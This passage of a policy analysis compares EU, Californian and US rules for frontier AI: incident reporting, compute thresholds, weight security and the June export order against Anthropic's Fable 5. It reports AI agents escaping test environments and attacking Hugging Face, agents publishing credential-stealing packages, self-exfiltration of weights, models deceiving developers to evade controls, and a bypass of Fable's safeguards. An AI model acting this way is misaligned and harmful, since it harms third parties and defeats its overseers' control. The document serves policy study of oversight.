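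No decision had followed by early December. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore used only its mildest powers, and nobody yet knows how a provider would respond to a demand for its weights or an order to withdraw a model.

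Leaving out compute records also makes it harder for regulators to check what providers report. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about both compute use and test results. The AI Office, like the supervisor under the FRONTIER Act, has no computing records of its own to check a provider's figure against.

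### What counts as a serious incident in Europe

Incident reports are supposed to alert the AI Office to dangers it has not thought to ask about. Whether a company must send one depends on what counts as a "serious incident", a term the Act defines only for AI systems, which are products built around a model. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, this is because lawmakers wrote the rules for products first and did not adapt the definition when they added the section on models after ChatGPT appeared.

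The definition covers four kinds of harm: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only harm to property could plausibly fit the attack on Hugging Face. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. Read literally, the Act didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

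The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", and the Code has a similar rule, which requires a first report within five days. LawAI argues that this covers breaches caused by the model as well as attacks on it, because the guidelines mention self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. This argument fits the purpose of the duty, which is to tell the regulator about dangers it can't see. But it is less certain as a reading of the Act, and neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court.

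A second dispute is over whether the Act covers unreleased models. It mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. Constantin notes that some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure of the companies' risk assessment. In the Hugging Face case, the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's role. Without Sol, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

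The companies' reporting of incidents has been mixed. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. Yet OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

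LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty partly explains the silence. Timing could be another reason, since the Commission could not fine anybody until August. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that Brussels had received reports but sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A better definition would not solve that problem, because developers can't report incidents they have not detected.

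LawAI proposes that the AI Office amend its guidelines to confirm that attacks by a model count, and that near misses count when they reveal a materially greater risk. It also suggests treating companies that report everything more leniently, an idea borrowed from aviation, where a pilot who reports a mistake can be protected from punishment. This seems sensible for honest mistakes, but prompt reporting shouldn't excuse repeated carelessness.

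### The state laws

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It supports starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois's SB 315 is too new to offer much evidence, while California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely.

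| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who needs a safety framework | Any provider of a covered model that follows the Code | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Who can read it | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The public | The public |
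| Time to report an incident | Two to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours |
| Outside check | Independent evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Authority | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the Attorney General sues | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |
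| Highest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

California's law combines the same duties as the EU Code. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and secures unreleased weights. Companies have begun to comply, at least with the duty to publish. Anthropic, for instance, published a framework for the California law in December 2025. The Attorney General can sue a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but California has no equivalent of the AI Office's power to inspect a model or withdraw it from the market.

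The fines also differ greatly in size. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A large company could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, though it would still have to worry about publicity from a lawsuit. The states also have less control over whether their laws last, because Congress could block them.

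### What California's reports would miss

Since January, developers have had to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. LawAI finds that the definition would often miss events like those of this summer. The first two categories, theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third covers catastrophes that cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

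An agent that escaped its test environment and broke into another company might therefore fall outside every category, and so might a foreign government's theft of a frontier model. The deception category comes closest to the July incident, but the developer must judge how much the risk of catastrophe has risen, and concern for its reputation gives it a strong incentive to conclude that the risk hasn't risen.

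Even when an incident qualifies for reporting, the state learns little about it. The developer gives the date, says why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and adds a short description. SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these cover only the assessments the developers have chosen to make. LawAI points out that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

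The public learns even less, because the office publishes only a yearly total without identifying details. The first total is due from January 2027, so nobody outside government can yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Anyone can read and criticise the frameworks, but the public can't see the incident reports that would show whether they work.

California has already accepted that the definition needs amending. Executive Order N-9-26 directs a state agency to recommend amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI wants theft of unreleased weights, evasion of a developer's controls and autonomous cyberattacks to be reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm. Reporting would then depend on events an engineer can observe rather than on a lawyer's estimate of risk, which the present law often requires.

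LawAI would also attach the duty to the developer rather than the model. SB 53 covers incidents only if they involve a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the public does not know whether OpenAI's internal model was that large. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the company, since the engineers who ran the test and the security team that failed to contain it were the same regardless of how much computation went into the model. LawAI also proposes letting the emergency office compel testimony, examine the systems involved and warn other developers exposed to the same failure.

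### The test case in Europe and California

The EU would learn about the test-case developer early if the developer planned to sell its model there. The Act applies wherever a provider is based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026), but a developer with no plans for the European market would have no duties to the Commission. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations is 30 times the EU threshold, so at a steady pace it would pass the threshold after about 3 percent of the training. The developer would know this when it planned the run and would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, training could finish before the developer had to register.

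If the developer followed the Code, it would have to write a framework despite its modest revenue, and find outside evaluators or show that an exception applied. The Commission could stop the release only if it had evidence strong enough for an interim order. When the cyber safeguards proved weak, the Commission could evaluate the model and then require the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict the model's sale. The July FRONTIER Act gives no equally clear power to order a repair before a catastrophe is imminent. But the developer might not have to report the weakness, in which case the AI Office would need to hear of it from somebody else.

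In California, the developer would not need a safety framework because its revenue is $200 million, which is below the threshold. It would still have to publish some information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Weak safeguards alone wouldn't count as such an incident, and the copied weights would count only once they had led to death or injury.

The EU rules deal with the theft more directly, since the Commission's guidelines list the copying of weights as an example of a serious breach. The AI Office would probably hear about the theft within days, but it has no authority over the thief or the chips the thief might rent. LawAI notes that the Act lets European regulators pass such information to American ones. That would help if the thief rented American chips, but the Act does not require the AI Office to share it.

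## Whether training compute can be the common trigger

An office that registers chips and tests models gains most from doing both if it can use the amount of training compute to decide which models to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a regime that relies on this connection. Developers would tell the government before a large training run, data centres would report how their chips were used, and a company that refused oversight could not accumulate advanced chips. Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and concedes that the case would be much weaker if it did not.

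Separate regimes don't need training compute as a common trigger. BIS has reason to keep chips from a foreign army whether or not 10^26 operations is the right threshold for testing a model, and evaluators could choose models by another criterion. The developer-centred design could also work without a compute trigger. The July FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold to define who is covered, but Congress could replace it with a spending test, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, without changing the duties.

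### From a cluster to a training run

Thresholds for models are based on the total operations in a training run, while thresholds for data centres are based on how many operations the chips could perform each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats these as different kinds of threshold because a cluster of chips can run finished models as well as train new ones. To convert one into the other, an official has to know how long the run lasted and how much of the chips' capacity it used.

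The Romney bill and President Biden's order set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, the capacity of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so 40 percent use is a more realistic assumption, and the run then takes 29 days. The table uses the same assumption for smaller clusters.

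| Cluster's peak capacity | Rough size in H100s | 10^25 operations (EU threshold) | 10^26 operations (US bills) | 3 × 10^26 operations (test case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 per second | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 87 days |
| 5 × 10^19 per second | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 174 days |
| 10^19 per second | 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 868 days |

A cluster half the reportable size can therefore train a covered model in two months, and its owner would not have to report anything. The developer in the test case could stay below the reportable size by training for six months instead of three.

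From a report on a larger cluster, an evaluator would learn that someone at a given site could train a covered model within a month, but not whether anyone had. Over a year at 40 percent use, the cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough for twelve runs at the American threshold. It could also be used all year to answer customers' questions. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

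The cloud provider's records are more useful, since a customer who holds tens of thousands of chips for weeks is probably training something. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports and send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared run. But the auditor would learn only that the chip was in use, so an evaluator would still have to ask the developer what the chip was running.

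### Why regulators chose compute

Training compute is easy to calculate. A common method multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token, or fragment of text, by the number of training tokens, then by six. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, puts the Chinese model Kimi K2 at about 30 billion parameters per token and 15 trillion training tokens. That makes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold.

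Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute without improving its methods would produce a worse model.

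The threshold also exempts small developers, though less so each year. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices. They also cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If that has continued, the same run cost around $30 million by the end of 2026.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best statistical evidence. It compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. With the developer and release period held constant, ten times as much training compute would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance.

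By contrast, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. After adjusting for developer and release date, the most efficient tenth of the major developers' models used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26.

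These results suggest that a compute threshold works well for identifying the first model to reach a new level of ability and poorly for identifying later models that reach it with less compute. But MMLU-Pro does not measure whether a model can break into a network or help make a pathogen, so the pattern could be different for dangerous abilities.

### How developers get more from less

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, so he has good reason to want compute thresholds to work. He argues that they work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and every model below the threshold is safe. Better training methods undermine both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year.

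At the low end of that range, training that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 25 months, and a regulator could lower the threshold in time. At the high end, the same drop would take less than seven months, which is faster than most agencies can write a rule. Each reduction in the threshold would also bring in more small companies, many of them with harmless models.

Developers can also shift computation to a later stage of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Models first learn from a huge body of text and then go through post-training, which improves how they reason and behave. Until about 2024, the first stage typically used a hundred times more compute than the second. New post-training methods then let developers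 cut the first stage's compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. By that estimate, a model that once needed 10^26 operations might need little more than 10^25.

Epoch AI adds that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, most of those models used less than 6 × 10^25 operations, and neither the Romney bill nor the FRONTIER Act would have covered them. The EU's threshold is low enough to cover GPT-4.

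This is weaker evidence against using compute as the trigger than it first appears. Expanding post-training took little compute only while post-training was a small part of the total, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. It also thought OpenAI had probably used more compute in total on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, counting experiments. A threshold based on the final training run leaves those experiments out.

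A developer can also start from somebody else's model. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, usually takes about 1 percent of the original training compute, according to Heim and Koessler. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26 or more, even though its total training compute had hardly changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a similar point about distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's answers.

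A law could count all of this computation. A recital in the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data in the total. Heim and Koessler advised against counting anything after the main training run, because the amounts were small and many companies fine-tune the same model. That advice looks out of date after GPT-5. It is still unclear whether a distilled model's total should include the training of the model it learned from. If it did, the threshold would cover many small models, most of them harmless.

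Models also use computation when people use them, for example to produce many answers and pick the best, or to reason for longer before replying. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that neither the EU threshold nor the one in Biden's order counts this computation. He suggests, as an illustration and not a measurement, that a model trained with 10^24 operations might, with enough computation during use, perform at a level that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations.

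Heavy computation during use would make training compute a weaker trigger for testing, but it could make cloud controls more valuable. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on a very large cluster, governments may already be watching that cluster. In practice, use is harder to monitor than training because it involves many small, often automated requests rather than one large, identifiable customer. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling how models run and found none adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself.

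### How much warning the first model gives

If a threshold mainly catches the first model with a new ability, its value depends on how soon other models gain that ability. Open-weight models matter most because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

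Epoch AI's later figure for the gap in cyber abilities, published on October 16, 2026 and listed in its *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

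A lag of this length is useful but short. If the government tests the first model before release, network defenders have the full four to seven months to prepare. If it starts a 90-day review on release day, they have one to four months left when the review ends.

The forum estimate for Kimi K2 suggests that some of the later models fall below a compute threshold, and the same source gives a similar figure for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The lag alone does not show that any do, since a developer could catch up by using just as much compute.

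### Other triggers

A trigger that identifies dangerous models well may be useless to a company that sells chips. The main alternatives to training compute all have this problem.

| Trigger | When officials can know it | What it misses | Use to chip and cloud authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Efficient small models, and computation during use | Good, because providers know their chips and hours |
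| Revenue and AI spending | From company accounts and plans | A small company that copies a large one cheaply | Poor, because each supplier sees only its own sales |
| Tested capability | After at least some training | Abilities that nobody tested for | Some, once evaluators share results |
| Classified cyber benchmark | After the NSA has tested the model | Dangers outside cyber | Little, unless the NSA shares the result |

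A spending test can capture growth that a test based on the final training run would miss. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's research computing bill grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, a period when its final training run probably shrank with GPT-5. But a spending test can also miss a relevant developer, since the test-case developer falls below Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample threshold.

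Tested capability is closest to what governments care about, but it is measured late and the result depends on how evaluators run the test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that scores can vary with the software around a model and with how much computation it may use. A score is therefore often a minimum, so a model that scores below the danger threshold might reach it with better software or more time. A model that does reach the threshold very probably has the ability being tested.

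The June 2026 executive order uses a classified cyber benchmark to decide which models its voluntary scheme covers. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to the test, but developers also cannot tell in advance whether their models will be covered, and a cloud provider could not apply the benchmark to a customer. The benchmark also leaves out a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

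Combining triggers is better than choosing one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk have different functions and cannot replace each other. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the safeguards. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a contaminant's concentration determines whether officials carry out a full risk assessment.

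Only the first of these two steps needs records of chips. A statute could require cloud providers to tell evaluators about very large rentals, and the evaluators could then carry out the second step. That supports a shared trigger for notification, but separate authorities could use the trigger as easily as a single agency could. The case for one agency would be stronger if chip controls also had to depend on the test results.

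### Letting test results decide which chips to control

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy has treated computing power as a measure of danger without defining the danger. Because there was no agreed test of what the controls should prevent, officials could turn a security rule into a trade negotiation, as they did with the H200 chip.

Their examples are mostly military. Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters, running on modules about fourteen times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese-origin dataset called Zhousidun helps small models recognise the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. No frontier threshold would apply to the models in either case. These cases show that compute is a bad measure of military danger in general, but they are weaker evidence about general-purpose models, which are the ones evaluators examine.

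Under the proposal, CAISI would design tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber abilities and run them on a secure government cluster. Each test would specify the data, conditions and hardware, and would check what a model can do as well as what it knows. Chip makers would have to give evaluators some access to new hardware before exporting it. If a model could carry out a dangerous task on a group of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to change its export thresholds immediately.

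The proposal would make officials base controls on evidence and would connect testing with chip controls without merging the agencies. Its main difficulty is that a test shows what hardware a model needs to run, while chip controls are most effective against training. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. When AISI had GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, attack a simulated company network, each attempt cost an estimated $46. A rule based on such a result would have to restrict ordinary hardware.

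An automatic trigger would also have to restrict more hardware each year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier models within a year. The trigger would soon cover gaming chips, which BIS could not realistically license. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge other risks, including that developers might optimise for the tests and that a single testing centre could become a bottleneck.

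A more modest version would require Commerce to review its thresholds after a serious test result and to publish its reasons if it left them unchanged. Test results could also justify relaxing controls on hardware that turned out to add little danger. If the danger came from running a model at scale, Commerce could tighten checks on large cloud customers instead of lowering the limit for every chip.

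### The missing data

Whether compute still predicts dangerous ability is a question that governments could answer. Mertens and colleagues supply a method, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of success = constant + b × log(training compute) + release period + developer + remainder

For this purpose, "success" would have to mean completing a dangerous task, such as carrying out a network attack or planning the production of a pathogen. The value of b would then measure how strongly compute raises the chance of success, and the remainder would measure how far individual models depart from that pattern. Evaluators would need to test every model with its refusals removed and at several fixed levels of computation during use. Otherwise, a model that refused the tasks would look incapable, and a model that reasoned for longer would look better trained.

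The study would have to report compute separately for the main training run, post-training, synthetic data generation and any larger teacher model. It would also need to include many models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because studying only covered models cannot show what the threshold misses. The most useful result for a legislator would be the share of dangerous models that each possible threshold misses, and how quickly that share grows. If the share stayed small for a year or two at a time, Congress could set a threshold and update it occasionally. If it rose sharply within months, a threshold could still give notice of the first dangerous model, but a regime that relied on it to find the rest would fail.

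No published dataset combines dangerous-capability scores with training compute. AISI and CAISI have the dangerous-capability scores, while Epoch AI lists training compute beside scores for general ability. The EU's AI Office could use its existing powers to collect both dangerous-capability scores and training compute for covered models. For smaller models, evaluators could begin with open-weight releases, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. They can download these models without the developer's permission, and if the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, they can work out the compute of the main training run.

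## Which regime should govern model weights

Unlike a chip, a file of model weights can be copied, and it can raise different legal problems depending on what people do with it. If an outsider copies the file, the developer has failed to keep it secure. If the developer publishes it, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the concern is misuse. If the developer sends it to a data centre abroad, that is an export. A thief who copied the file, took it to another country and posted it online could raise all three problems.

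Most people who use a frontier model never handle its weights. They use a hosted model, sending prompts to the developer's servers and receiving answers, so a rule about weights doesn't cover them. In June 2026 the US government tried to cover them through export law, and the result is the best evidence so far on who should hold power over models.

### Guarding the file

The EU's Code, California's law and the FRONTIER Act all make large developers responsible for guarding their weights and let them write much of the security plan themselves. The plan's required strength depends on who might try to steal the weights, and governments worry most about thieves working for foreign states.

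*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks priorities for AI security, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. The top ten also included two ways of protecting weights in hardware: running models inside sealed-off parts of a chip, and building tamper-resistant modules to hold the weights. The group of experts was small, and some authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations.

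Gekker and colleagues argue that a company can't withstand a determined state alone. It needs help vetting staff who can access the weights, and classified warnings about who is trying to break in. A legal duty to be secure provides neither. Legislators are also imposing that duty before anyone has settled how to check compliance, since methods for auditing a developer's security are seventh on the list of work still to do.

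The developer's supervisor is best placed to set the security standard for model weights, because it can find out what a thief would gain from them. But a developer that discovers an intruder may hesitate to tell a supervisor that can fine it $1 million a day. Developers would probably tell CISA more, since it mostly advises companies and helps them after attacks. A sensible division would have the supervisor set the standard and CISA pass on warnings and help with break-ins.

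Export law can also protect weights, but it restricts access by nationality. Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a licence requirement for the weights of a hosted model would mainly affect the developer's own foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to repair a faulty safeguard. The requirement also wouldn't restrict a disloyal American. A security rule can instead limit access to the few people who need it, regardless of nationality.

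### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to put chips and model weights under one export system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, remained largely barred from buying them. Data-centre operators that wanted general permission to import chips had to meet security standards.

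The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies from the allied countries could receive such weights without an individual licence if they stored them securely. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because an adversary could download the better one.

There was good reason for the Diffusion Rule to cover model weights and chips together, since anyone who receives a frontier model's weights needs chips to run it. The rule would also have helped in the test case of the foreign-owned developer. If the developer rents chips in Ohio, no one now has to tell any American authority about the training run. The rule would have required the developer to get BIS's permission before sending the finished weights to a Chinese parent, but would have let it send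 them to a Norwegian parent under the security conditions.

BIS would still have known little about how dangerous the models were, because the rule selected them by training compute, not test results. A future rule could leave control of transfers with BIS but have the evaluators identify dangerous models and the developers' supervisor set storage standards.

The rule was never tested. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS did not remove the rule from the regulations until November 2026, so in June 2026 the government still had an export control on weights on its books. It had promised not to use that control, which would not have applied to Anthropic's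 customers anyway.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days before the government acted. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed the model before release. On June 10 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

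Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reportedly found a way round Fable's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that the order followed within about a day. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later refused to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation.

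Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He required a licence for any foreign person's access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company shut both models down worldwide.

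Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 he allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* that he made no such exception for Fable 5, the model most customers used. He withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day.

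In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. It also trained a new filter that it says blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

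### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick cited as legal grounds a power in the Export Control Reform Act to put interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the rule on items that might reach foreign military-intelligence users. He gave Anthropic no technical details.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account in public. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the company and the government had demonstrated a serious weakness that could help make a cyber weapon work. By this account, the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to repair the model or withdraw it.

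Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic thought no developer could achieve perfect resistance and warned that the government's standard would stop almost every new release. It did not mention the request Sacks described.

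Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, and Anthropic found in its tests that less capable models could reproduce the results. But a demonstration shows only what was tried. The public record doesn't rule out that a patient attacker with a stronger model could have used a technique that produced minor findings to produce worse ones. It also doesn't show why the government had to shut out every foreigner at once.

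### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if the danger was serious, the order was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein distinguished three things that an export control on AI might cover.

| What the government controls | Whom the control reaches | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Mostly the developer's foreign staff | Customers never receive them |
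| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for help with a controlled item | Lutnick did not say which answers or items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service |

The government chose the broadest option. It relied on the deemed export doctrine, which treats an American company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The dispute is largely over what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that BIS has usually applied the term to handing over something that reveals the technology, such as source code. A Fable user sees only answers, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

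The government's best reply is that foreigners can use distillation to copy a model from its answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If someone can reproduce much of what a model does from enough of its answers, giving them access comes closer to giving away technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs.

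That comparison is persuasive, but it concerns foreigners in the United States and does not settle the matter for users abroad. The main obstacle in their case is BIS's own advice. Mayer Brown lists opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the agency treated remote access to software as outside export control, and all three were still on its website in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate did not. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

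BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 does not settle which regime should govern model weights. It attaches a condition to chips, which are exported physical goods, whereas the developer of a hosted model may not have exported anything.

NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that a customer, the Californian legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access. The company asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. According to Rasser, Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February.

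No judge ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order. Anthropic had the most at stake but never joined the suit, and it publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. A developer that loses its main product has a strong reason to negotiate its quick return rather than spend months in court, so the government could use the same power again without a court reviewing it.

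### Wrong tool or hasty decision

Rasser argues that the government used export law because Congress had given it nothing better. He proposes a review agency with graded powers, which might respond to a narrow weakness by requiring only a repair and closer monitoring. Anthropic's new filter supports this proposal. If the company could block the technique within 18 days, an order to repair Fable, perhaps with temporary limits on its cyber functions, would probably have dealt with the danger while other customers kept working.

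The government could also take the milder step of asking. By Sacks's account, it tried this with Anthropic and failed. When it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, OpenAI agreed, but by then every developer had seen what could follow a refusal. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme.

Critics of the order object instead to the government having this power at all. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether officials now have a kill switch to use on American laboratories whenever somebody reports a flaw. On this view, a new statute would make the power seem more legitimate without solving the problem.

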